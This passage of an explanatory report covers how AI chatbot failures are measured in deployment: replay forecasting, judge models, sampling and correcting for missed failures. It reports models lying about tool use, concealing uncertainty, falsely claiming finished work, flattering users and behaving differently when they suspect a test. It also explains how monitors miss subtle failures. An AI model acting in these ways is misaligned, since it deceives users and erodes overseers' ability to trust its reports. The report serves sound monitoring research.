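| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
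| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

Replay was most useful for forecasting how often the model would lie about tools. That rate tripled, and an operator that had assumed no change would have missed the increase. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched the web. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

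Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were also made after the launch. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the replay system after the release, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the results. They therefore could not adjust the forecasts to fit the results. But anyone deciding whether to launch would have had only the March set, which also did no better than assuming no change.

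### Why some forecasts were far off

A forecast can fail because users start asking different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the live service accurately. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. This kept the users and the model constant, so any large difference from the real rates had to come from the replay.

Imperfect replay was the main cause of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the problem arose because the system they used to generate responses differed from the live one, and they have since changed it. They estimate that with a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

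Conversations that use tools are harder to replay, because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause damage. For coding tasks, OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' outputs. At first, a judge comparing a real and a simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. Giving the simulating model the original session, the code as it was at the time, and examples of past tool outputs raised this to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

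OpenAI now uses replay before some launches, but the check in step 5 has not always been possible. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reported that it couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the replay system had changed too much. It did replay GPT-5.5's conversations through GPT-5.5, and the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for the other misbehaviour. These figures suggest that the replay is more faithful, but replaying a model's own conversations doesn't test whether OpenAI can predict a new model's behaviour.

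### What replay offers for silent failures

Replay does not depend on user reactions, such as complaining, pressing thumbs-up or closing the window, because users never receive the new responses.

To detect deception and similar misbehaviour, OpenAI also gives the judges the model's private reasoning, which users can't see. A user who asks for a hotel's opening date and gets a confident reply can't tell that the model labelled the date a guess in its reasoning. The four most common kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 were all of this type, and each occurred in roughly one response in 300 to 500. Users may have noticed some of these cases, but the judges didn't rely on users noticing them.

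Replay can also turn up failures nobody had thought to look for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulated launch of that model and found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have used the audit to learn of it before the release. This is encouraging, but it's only one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

Private reasoning may become less useful as evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this model's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

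Another advantage is that replayed conversations don't look much like tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real traffic. It classed 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the replayed ones and nearly all of the conventional tests as tests. This matters because models can behave differently when tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse on safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model what the test was for made a significant difference, but telling it that it was being tested did not.

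Replays may resemble real sessions less closely for newer models. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks through GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions. The original sessions came from several other models, so part of the difference may come from Astra itself rather than from replaying.

Replay is poor at finding very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. That shouldn't matter for ordinary sycophancy, which is much more common. A more relevant limit is that replay produces only one new response per conversation, so it can't show a model gradually giving way over 20 turns. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in early experiments with several turns, but they weren't forecasting sycophancy.

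### Sycophancy was not on the list

None of the 20 categories was sycophancy. The closest were reinforcing delusional beliefs, encouraging emotional reliance and concealing uncertainty. The first covers only an extreme form of validation, and a model can encourage a bad business plan without doing any of the three. For the first two, replay forecast rates below GPT-5.2's, but the actual rates were above them. The high correlation is therefore no evidence that replay can forecast sycophancy.

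Nothing in the replay method rules out testing for sycophancy. OpenAI describes replay as a way to simulate any property of a model in use, and it could already score sycophancy when it launched GPT-5. But a judge reading a single response, whether replayed or logged, can't tell whether the user's opinion changed that response.

An operator could combine the two kinds of re-querying by replaying each conversation through the new model twice, once as logged and once without the user's opinion. One answer to each version is too little to judge a single conversation, but it can be enough to estimate the average effect across many. Suppose the operator does this with 1,000 career questions, and the share of answers against quitting falls from 90% without the opinion to 40% with it. The standard error of that 50-point drop would be about 1.8 points, compared with 10.5 for the 30 runs of each version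 in the pharmacist's case. The operator would need 2,000 answers to estimate how much users' opinions change the new model's answers overall.

### When the forecast and the check share a blind spot

OpenAI uses the same graders for the forecast and the check after release. This makes the two rates comparable, but any failure the graders miss will be absent from both.

In a hypothetical example, a new model gives 3,000 sycophantic responses per 100,000, but the judge detects only 600 of them, so the replay forecasts 600. After release, the judge again finds 600 in live traffic, and the forecast looks perfect even though it missed four-fifths of the failures.

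The forecast can also get the direction of the change wrong. Suppose the old model gave 2,000 sycophantic responses per 100,000, but in a cruder style, so the judge detected 1,000 of them. The forecast and the check would then both show a 40% fall in sycophancy, when it had risen by half.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their graders "have been validated but may be imperfect". The graders ran on GPT-5 Thinking, an older model from the same family as those they judged, so they probably share some errors with those models. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns that its judge for fabricated facts raises more false alarms than its other judges. An accurate forecast shows that the replay resembled real use, but the judge could still have misgraded both.

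The search for new failures has a similar weakness. After GPT-5.4's release, the audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 conversations. Williams and colleagues concluded that there was probably none that occurred in more than about 0.003% of conversations. At that rate, they would expect around 20 cases, and the chance of fewer than 10 would be 0.5%. But the calculation assumes that the audit always detects a new kind of failure that occurs at least 10 times. If the audit can't recognise subtle flattery, it will miss it however often it occurs.

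### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can't use OpenAI's private logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried replay with WildChat, a public dataset. They took 100,000 of its conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response. The resulting rates of misbehavior differed from those in real ChatGPT traffic by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

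*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. The estimated rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider could therefore tell a common failure from a very rare one, but could not estimate its rate precisely.

WildChat was least accurate on six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with tool use and longer tasks. These include lying about tools, concealing uncertainty and claiming that unfinished work is done, which are among the failures users are least able to see. They report errors about 37 times as large for this group as for the rest. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all the deception-related categories, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than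 its size.

Outsiders also can't normally read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld this reasoning from the judge, the average error for those categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Outsiders can use public conversations to compare models from different companies on the same prompts. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking judge whether each response contained anything misaligned. Eleven of those models had also been tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses made-up conversations, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

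The judge may have favoured OpenAI's models, a risk that Sheahan and Carroll compare to "marking its own homework". They repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge, and only 5 of 105 pairs changed places. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would be a better test.

A university or regulator could add a sycophancy judge to the same setup and compare chatbots without any company's permission. The comparison would cover the API versions of the models, not the consumer apps. Sycophancy was not among the 19 categories, so OpenAI's validation doesn't show how closely the measured rate would match the rate in real use.

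## Reviewing random samples and estimating what was missed

OpenAI's forecasts can match its checks after release even when the judge misses the same failures in both. To estimate how many failures a judge misses, people have to read a random sample of the conversations it passed.

### Why chance has to choose

Complaints, sentiment searches and judge models all select conversations for particular reasons, so those conversations differ systematically from the rest. In a random sample of all traffic, every conversation has a known probability of being selected. The sample differs from the rest only by chance, and reviewers can calculate how large the resulting error is likely to be.

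A sample that looks random can still leave out some users. If staff may read only the chats of users who agreed to share them, the results describe only those users. One person's conversations also tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 conversations from 50 heavy users are less informative than 1,000 from different people. An operator can account for this by treating each user's conversations as a single unit when calculating the margin of error. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, did the equivalent by resampling whole papers.

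### How precise a sample is

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 random conversations and find 10 failures. The estimated prevalence is 1%. The textbook 95% interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), runs from 0.4% to 1.6%, but this formula works badly when there are few failures. The Wilson method, a standard alternative, gives about 0.5% to 1.8%, or about 5,000 to 18,000 failures in a million conversations.

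If the reviewers find no failures, the textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, as if they had proved that there were none. It is better to calculate how common failures could be without appearing in the sample. If the true prevalence is p, the chance of finding none in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so a sample of 1,000 with no failures puts the prevalence below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Sheahan and Carroll use the same relation when they say that 100,000 samples would probably reveal a behaviour that occurs 0.003% of the time.

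Lawyers have long used such samples and misread them. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents for the relevant ones. Many protocols call for checking 2,399 documents because a sample of that size gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls this "an odd fixation on the number 2399".

Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, show why a fixed margin of error of 2 points is a problem when estimating something rare. If the estimate is that 2% of Canadians believe the Earth is flat, the margin is as large as the estimate, and the range is 0% to 4%. The real margin depends on what the sample contains. With 48 flat-earthers in a sample of 2,400, an exact calculation gives 1.48% to 2.65%. That range is much narrower, but the estimate is still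 uncertain by hundreds of thousands of people.

### Reading more where failures are likely

Reviewers of a simple random sample spend most of their time on the kinds of conversations where failures are rare. In stratified sampling, the operator divides the traffic into groups, draws a random sample from each, and weights each group's results by the group's size.

| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Failures found | Failure rate |
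|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 10,000 | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| Everything else | 90,000 | 500 | 5 | 1% |

The operator would expect 1,200 failures in the first group and 900 in the second, or 2.1% of all conversations. Without weights, the sample gives 65 failures in 1,000, or 6.5%. This is about three times too high because half the sample came from a tenth of the traffic.

The overall estimate is only slightly more precise than one from a simple random sample of 1,000, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points instead of 0.9. The 12% estimate for advice improves more, with a margin of about 3 points instead of 6, because a simple random sample would have contained only about 100 advice conversations.

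### The elusion test

Lawyers use a form of stratified sampling to estimate what their searches missed. After software and reviewers have picked out the documents they consider relevant, someone checks a random sample of the discarded ones. The share of that sample that is relevant is called the elusion rate.

An operator can do the same with a judge model. In this invented case, the judge flags 20,000 of 1,000,000 conversations.

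| | Conversations | Result of checking a sample | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 60% are real | 12,000 |
| Unflagged | 980,000 | 20 failures in 2,000 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 21,800 |

Recall is the share of all failures that the judge flagged:

12,000 ÷ (12,000 + 9,800) ≈ 55%

The judge missed almost half of the failures, although its elusion rate, the share of passed conversations that contained a failure, was only 1%. It passed 980,000 conversations, so about 9,800 with failures went undetected. Grossman and Cormack point out that even a search that finds nothing can have a low elusion rate. Here, a judge that flagged no conversations would have an elusion rate of only 2.2%.

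The 20 failures in the unflagged sample could easily have been 13 or 30. The Wilson interval for the elusion rate runs from 0.65% to 1.54%, which means between about 6,400 and 15,100 missed failures, and recall between 44% and 65%. That range includes only the sampling error from the unflagged sample. If the 60% came from checking 400 flagged conversations, including its uncertainty would barely widen the range, so the operator should spend any extra reviewing time on unflagged conversations. Halving the range would take a total sample of about 8,000 unflagged conversations.

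### How elusion tests go wrong

If an operator assumed that all 20,000 flagged conversations were real failures without checking them, it would calculate a recall of 67%. Lawyers make the same mistake when they sample only the discarded documents.

Sampling only the documents that a search left unread can also miss reviewers' mistakes. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest, who works for a litigation-support company, gives an invented example with 5 million documents. Software leaves 4 million unread, and reviewers mark 250,000 of the rest as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant. Sampling only the unread documents gives an estimated recall of 76%. But the reviewers wrongly rejected 300,000 relevant documents and accepted 25,000 irrelevant ones, so sampling all three groups lowers the estimate to 37%.

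The law firm Redgrave found such a gap in a study of 45,004 documents from an opioid archive. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that a 24-person team working with ranking software found 64% of the relevant documents. According to ACEDS, the software's elusion test had put recall at 100% because it covered only documents the software had discarded, while reviewers' decisions caused most of the misses.

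Many AI monitors work in stages. Anthropic's search for disempowering conversations, for example, used a small model to screen out most of the traffic and a larger one to rate what remained. An operator with such a system needs to sample the conversations rejected at each stage. If the small model keeps 85% of failures and the larger one recognises 85% of those, the system catches only 72% of failures overall.

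Grossman and Cormack recommend checking 400 documents that the search accepted, 400 that reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software excluded. The checkers receive all 2,400 shuffled together, without knowing which group each came from. If none of the 1,600 is relevant, the relevant share of the excluded documents is probably no higher than 0.23%. The 3 ÷ n rule gives 0.19% because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. Among 980,000 unflagged conversations, 0.23% would still be about 2,250 failures.

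Hiding the groups matters because people who know they are checking discards have a reason to find nothing. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues compared elusion tests, which sample the discards, with a fuller test that also counted documents the first reviewers had mislabelled. When the original reviewers did the elusion test, it gave higher recall than the fuller test in five of six categories. Independent reviewers were no more dependable. In one category they put recall at 93%, while the fuller test gave 43%. Two of the researchers had developed a rival to the commercial product involved in the comparison, so they were not neutral. Still, the researchers' explanation for the bias would apply equally to an AI company's staff checking their own monitor.

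### Correcting the judge's count

Reviewing a sample also lets an operator correct the share of conversations that a judge flags. The correction needs two figures for the judge:

- Sensitivity is another name for recall.
- Specificity is the share of sound conversations that it leaves unflagged.

The flagged share is a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

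Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 9% of conversations and has a sensitivity of 80%. If its specificity is 95%, the true prevalence is (0.09 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75, or about 5%. If its specificity is 99%, the prevalence is (0.09 − 0.01) ÷ 0.79, or about 10%. A difference of four percentage points in specificity nearly doubles the result. The 9% matches Anthropic's published figure for personal guidance, but the error rates are invented, so neither result is an estimate for Claude.

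*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether a judge overcounts or undercounts depends on the true rate. A judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity overcounts when the true rate is below 20%, because false alarms outnumber misses, and undercounts when it is above that.

The correction can also produce a negative prevalence, which is impossible. If the specificity in the example were 90%, the formula would give −1.4%, because false alarms alone should have produced more flags than the judge raised. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tests whether the items that AI models recommend exist in a catalogue, reports negative rates for one film catalogue. The specificity estimate there was based on only three examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

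Even about a hundred labels may be too few to estimate prevalence precisely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* measured its judge's specificity on 94 examples. The judge got 91 right, which gives a specificity of 97% with a 95% interval of about 91% to 99%. If a judge with that interval flagged 9% of conversations, the true prevalence could be anywhere from zero to about 10%.

Lee and colleagues therefore calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's measured error rates. They also show how to divide the human labels between sound conversations and failures. After a pilot with about 10 examples of each, the operator works out which error rate adds more to the uncertainty and collects more examples for it. In the 5% case, the best split is about ten sound conversations for every failure. With 1,000 sound conversations and 100 failures, the margin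 would be about 1.8 points, compared with 2.3 for an even split of the same 1,100 labels.

Finding those 100 failures is the hard part, because people have to identify them without relying on the judge's flags. If the failures came only from conversations the judge flagged, its measured sensitivity would always be 100%. At a prevalence of 5%, reviewers would need to read about 2,000 random conversations.

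An operator may want to know only whether the failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts that limit into the share of conversations the judge would be expected to flag if the failure rate were exactly at the limit. For a limit of 5% and a judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, that share is 0.05 + (0.80 − 0.05) × 0.05, or 8.75%. The operator should compare the share the judge actually flags with 8.75%, not 5%, allowing for sampling error.

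### Combining people's labels with the judge's

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them. People label a random sample of conversations, and the judge labels both the sample and all the other traffic:

prevalence = people's rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in all traffic − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose people find failures in 6% of the sample. The judge flags 10% of the same conversations but only 9% of all traffic, which suggests that the sample has a slightly higher share of bad conversations than traffic overall. With λ at 0.5, the method lowers the estimate from 6% to 5.5%. PPI++, a refined version, sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. When the judge's labels carry little information, λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

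The next table compares the methods for the judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, assuming a true prevalence of 5.3%, a random sample of 1,000 conversations labelled by people, and millions labelled by the judge.

| Method | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|
| People's labels alone | 1.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.9 points |
| PPI++ | 1.1 points |

In this case, the Rogan–Gladen correction is worse than ignoring the judge. PPI++ makes the 1,000 human labels about as useful as 1,500. Fiedler (2026) reports in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

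Lee and colleagues show that the older correction still works when failures are more or less common in the labelled conversations than in current traffic, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. An operator could then measure those rates once and reuse them, whereas PPI++ needs a fresh random sample for each model.

But the judge's error rates may change when the chatbot does. As with replay, a new model that flatters more subtly can seem to have improved, and correcting with the old error rates doesn't prevent this. If the true prevalence rises from 5.3% to 6% while the judge's sensitivity falls from 80% to 50%, the corrected estimate is 3.6%.

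Fiedler found a reversal like this in real data. The study compared two models' answers to biology questions and measured the judges' quality with J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. One judge's J was 0.38 on the first model's answers and 0.09 on the second's. Using one set of error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends measuring and reporting J separately for each model before trusting a corrected comparison. Operators who do this save less labelling work by reusing old labels.

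### Planting known failures

When failures are rare, reviewers must read many randomly sampled conversations to find each one. An operator can test its monitor more quickly by adding known failures to the logs, where no user will see them. If the monitor flags 160 of 200 planted failures, its recall on them is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 85%. The operator must label the planted conversations so it can exclude them from the real counts.

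The 80% applies only to failures like the planted ones. Staff who write a sycophantic answer for a test tend to make the flattery obvious, so the monitor will probably do worse on real answers. To get more realistic examples, the operator could re-ask logged questions with the user's opinion removed and collect the original answers wherever the new ones differ, but these would test only one kind of sycophancy.

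Planting known failures works better for detecting a faulty monitor than for estimating how many failures it misses. A monitor that misses most of the obvious cases needs repair, but one that catches them all may still miss half of the subtle ones. An operator can also plant known failures among the conversations it gives to human reviewers, to check whether the reviewers are still paying attention.

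### Comparing what two monitors find

Capture-recapture comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, return them to the lake, and count how many fish in a second catch are marked. If a quarter of them are, the first catch probably included about a quarter of the fish in the lake.

With two monitors, the estimate of all failures is:

total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

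Suppose monitor A finds 400 real failures and monitor B finds 300, with 120 in common. A found 120 of B's 300 failures, which suggests that it finds 40% of all failures and that the total is about 1,000. Together, the monitors found 580 different failures and missed about 420. The calculation uses only real failures, so people need to remove the false alarms first.

The formula assumes that B is no more likely to find a failure that A found than one that A missed. That assumption is wrong when both monitors miss the same kinds of failure. Suppose there are 1,000 failures, half of them blatant and half subtle, and neither monitor can detect the subtle ones. A finds 80% of the blatant failures and B finds 60%, independently of each other. They again find 400 and 300, but now have 240 in common, so the estimate is 400 × 300 ÷ 240, or 500, which leaves out all 500 subtle failures.

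Two judge models are likely to produce an estimate that is too low, since strong models often make the same mistakes even when different companies build them. Combining a judge with a different kind of monitor, such as a search for unhappy users, can make the estimate too high. If the judge mostly finds failures that left users pleased and the search mostly finds failures that annoyed them, they will find few of the same failures. An operator can use capture-recapture to check whether two similar judges have clearly missed many failures, but a low estimate doesn't prove that they haven't.

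### Who can recognise the failures

All of these estimates depend on the human labels being correct. Although sampling protects an operator from bad luck in choosing conversations, it doesn't correct the errors of reviewers who can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* gives reviewers eight statements to rate from 1 to 5, such as whether the chatbot questioned the user's assumptions or showed excessive flattery. They cover uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Because the statements describe behaviour, reviewers can use them to rate personal advice that has no correct answer.

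The researchers had 838 conversations with chatbots that they had instructed to be either agreeable or challenging. Three AI models each rated every conversation once. People rated only a small selection, in two studies with 291 and 295 participants who each read one conversation. Both people and models gave the agreeable chatbots higher scores. The gap was 2.32 standard deviations in the first human study, 1.57 in the second, and between 4.5 and 5.1 for the models.

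The larger gap partly reflects how much 300 different people vary in their use of a five-point scale, so it doesn't mean the models are better reviewers. The researchers didn't test whether the models agreed with each other about individual conversations, which an operator would need to know. The chatbots were also following instructions to flatter or challenge, so telling them apart was much easier than finding mild sycophancy in ordinary traffic.

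Participants who noticed more obsequiousness trusted the chatbot less and thought its information was worse. Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to either rating, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.02. A reviewer who judges answers by their general quality may therefore mark down gushing praise but pass a sober answer that endorses the user's bad plan.

The researchers suggest that reviewers may be more sensitive to sycophancy than users because they aren't the ones being flattered. But this advantage shrinks when a reviewer shares the user's opinion. For example, a reviewer who thinks most bosses are unreasonable may see nothing wrong when the assistant agrees that a user's boss is unreasonable after hearing only the user's side.

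The scale also can't replace knowledge of the subject. An answer that agrees with a claim scores high for agreement whether the claim is true or false. A reviewer who has never heard of botulism would see a friendly answer and a grateful user in the garlic conversation and pass it, missing the risk just as the user did.

### How far expert reviewers agree

Expert reviewers help with missing knowledge, but they often disagree. The best evidence of this comes from reviews of legal documents, not AI conversations. Harbison and colleagues observed experienced barristers working in pairs, with the same briefing, on an Irish lawsuit worth about $1 billion. Across 12 reviews, the two barristers in a pair agreed on the relevance of 56% to 97% of the documents they both read. For one category, agreement was 89% in one review and 56% in another.

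Many of the disagreements were serious. Pairs of reviewers rated documents on a four-level scale for three of the categories, and in one category they differed by at least two levels on about a fifth of the documents. Some reviewers also drifted from the instructions as the work went on. In one group of four, a barrister was still marking nearly every document relevant when a colleague's rate had fallen to 3%. Adding a senior reviewer didn't resolve the disagreements, because the solicitors who checked the work disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other.

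Failures are rare in a random sample of AI conversations, so two reviewers would agree on nearly all of the conversations by chance. An operator should therefore look at how often the reviewers agree on the conversations that at least one of them called a failure.

Reviewers also miss a lot. Grossman and Cormack cite three studies in which people found, on average, between 50% and 59% of the relevant documents. They suggest having three reviewers vote on each document, though they say few projects do this. If each reviewer independently recognised 70% of failures, a majority vote would catch 78%, but voting wouldn't help with failures that all three lacked the knowledge to recognise.

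The effect on the elusion test depends on which failures the reviewers miss. For the judge with an estimated recall of 55%, if reviewers overlook a quarter of the failures in both samples, the true total is about 29,000, not 21,800, but recall is still 55% because the error affects both parts of the sum in the same proportion. In this sense, a fair comparison doesn't require perfect reviewers, as Grossman argues in *Selected publications*.

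For sycophancy, reviewers probably recognise a larger share of the failures in the flagged sample than in the unflagged one. The failures the judge flagged are probably blatant and easy for people to recognise too, while those it passed are probably subtler. If reviewers recognise every failure in the flagged sample but only half of those in the unflagged sample, the judge has missed 19,600 failures and its recall is 38%.

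Overstrict reviewers cause the opposite error. If they wrongly mark just 0.5% of sound conversations as failures, about 10 of the 20 failures in the unflagged sample are false alarms, and the judge's true recall is about 71%. The operator can correct this by asking a specialist to recheck only those 20 conversations. Finding the failures that reviewers missed would take much more work, because someone who knows what the first reviewers didn't would have to reread the other 1,980.

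## The methods compared, and what is known about their miss rates

Random-sample review depends on reviewers being able to recognise a failure, and the other two methods also have weaknesses. The costs in this table come from the worked example below it.

| | Transcript mining | Counterfactual re-querying | Random-sample review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Logs and a judge model | The logged question, a version without the opinion, and a copy of the live system | Access to all traffic, and qualified reviewers |
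| What it can find | Failures that show in the transcript and that the judge can recognise | Answers that change with the user's opinion | Any failure that a reviewer can recognise |
| What it misses | Errors the judge would make too, and sycophancy that reads like sensible advice | Errors that every user would receive, and praise for everyone | Failures too rare to turn up in the sample, or beyond the reviewers' knowledge |
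| Cost per conversation | About half a cent | About 30 cents, plus rewriting | About $10 per reviewer |
| Who can run it | The operator, or outsiders using public conversations | The operator, or outsiders using their own questions | Only the operator, for live traffic |
| Does it estimate prevalence? | Only after correction for the judge's errors | No, it estimates how much opinions change the answers | Yes, with a margin of error |

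In the garlic seller's case, the judge would have to recognise the botulism risk, and re-asking would catch the failure only if the model warns users who mention no plan. Reviewers who sample 5,000 conversations out of a million have a 1 in 200 chance of reading that conversation. They can still use the sample to estimate how common such answers are.

Replay isn't in the table because it produces new answers without judging them. The operator still needs a judge or reviewers to find the failures.

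### What each method costs

*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 60 answers per topic for Contrastive Anchor Probing, 30 without a user preference and 30 with one. At 60 answers per conversation, a service that handles a million conversations a month would have to generate 60 million answers a month to check them all, or 300,000 to check a random 5,000.

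Model prices vary widely and change often. This example assumes a price of $1 per million tokens (words or parts of words) that the model reads and $5 per million that it writes.

| Task | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge one transcript | 3,000 | 400 | $0.005 |
| Write one new answer | 1,500 | 500 | $0.004 |
| Label that answer | 800 | 40 | $0.001 |

An expert who earns $60 an hour and spends ten minutes on each conversation costs $10 per conversation. The monthly totals are:

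| Method | Random 5,000 | All 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript mining | $25 | $5,000 |
| Re-asking, with 60 answers each | $1,500 | $300,000 |
| Review by one expert | $50,000 | $10 million |

The operator can choose a cheap model as the judge, but re-asking has to use the chatbot's own model. If that model cost ten times as much, re-asking would cost $12,300 for the sample and about $2.5 million for all traffic.

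Most conversations don't need re-asking, because the user's opinion has no bearing on the answer. If advice and opinion questions make up 10% of the sample, the operator needs only 30,000 answers, which cost $150. Rewriting the questions would then cost more, at $2,500 for 500 questions if a person paid $60 an hour spends five minutes on each.

An operator with a smaller budget could re-ask a higher proportion of questions on the subjects where reversals are most common, and weight the results accordingly. Across the 17 models that Jiang and colleagues tested, the reversal rate was 39% for education, 32% for both relationships and the workplace, 13% for health and 7% for the environment. They suggest that models reverse less often where there is a widely shared norm than where the choice seems personal. The researchers wrote the topics themselves, so an operator should check whether its own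 users' questions follow the same pattern.

### Studies that used two methods on the same conversations

No one appears to have published results from all three methods on the same live conversations, or reported how often transcript mining and re-asking find the same failures. A few studies have made narrower comparisons.

The closest work is Zhang and colleagues' study of the coffee-ordering agent, in which people reviewed the same conversations as the automated monitor. The monitor's recall was low, but the samples were small, with 95% intervals of 6% to 55% for one batch and 0% to 14% for another. The conversations came from a test program that favoured the situations the monitor handled worst, so the monitor might do better with real customers.

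The human reviewers missed defects too. Two people separately labelled 80 of the agent's conversations without seeing the judge's output. One flagged 15 and the other flagged 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had found a real defect that the other had missed. Capture-recapture gives an estimate of 15 × 9 ÷ 8, or about 17 defective conversations, only one more than the 16 they flagged between them. This estimate excludes any defects too subtle for either person to notice.

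A much larger comparison measured hostility from users rather than failures by the AI. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, ran two detectors on the same 1.5 million user messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M. One searched for hostile or coercive phrases, and the other used OpenAI's moderation labels for harassment and hate. The first flagged 31,755 messages and the second 16,484, but only 3,240 messages were flagged by both.

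Many of those flags were false alarms. Based on the study's precision figures, the first detector found about 12,400 real cases and the second about 2,210, with about 1,130 found by both. A capture-recapture estimate of the total would be roughly 24,000, which suggests the two detectors together found more than half.

The study's check of unflagged messages suggests that the detectors missed far more cases than capture-recapture estimated. Of 29 messages that neither detector had flagged, 4 were missed cases, or 14% (interval 5.5% to 30.6%). If those 29 were typical of the 1.4 million unflagged messages, the detectors missed about 200,000 cases. The sample is tiny, and the check may have used a broader definition of mistreatment. Even so, the difference shows that capture-recapture can be badly wrong when two detectors look for different things and both miss a third kind of case.

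Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared judges with users by repeating their planted-error test on answers to which real users had objected. When a weak model did the rewriting, the judge preferred the rewrite that fixed the problem 54% of the time, compared with 34% when a strong model did it. Searching for user reactions could therefore find problems that a judge would miss if it saw only the answers.

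The exact percentages are uncertain because a model also decided which rewrites had fixed the problem. Its decisions agreed poorly with a human check on these real conversations (kappa 0.24), though agreement was higher on the answers with planted errors, where the fault was known (kappa 0.81).

Participants in *MonitrLLM* rated their conversations 4.19 out of 5 on average, even though 23% of the conversations had failed. The researchers counted a failure only if the participant's note or rating indicated one, so the 23% excludes failures participants never noticed. It also covers only the conversations that participants chose to submit.

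Potts and Sudhof used both mining and replay on 2,000 WildChat prompts, but the replay produced new answers. Their study can therefore compare failure rates, but it can't show whether the two methods find the same failures. Sheahan and Carroll compared replayed public conversations with ChatGPT's real traffic, using the same categories of failure but different conversations.

### Published figures on missed failures

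Several of the published figures look like miss rates or could be mistaken for them. Each measures something different.

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | Visible failures, as a share of the failures that a judge found in WildChat | Potts and Sudhof |
| Almost 90% | Conversations kept by a small screening model, as a share of those that a larger model rated moderate or severe | Sharma and colleagues |
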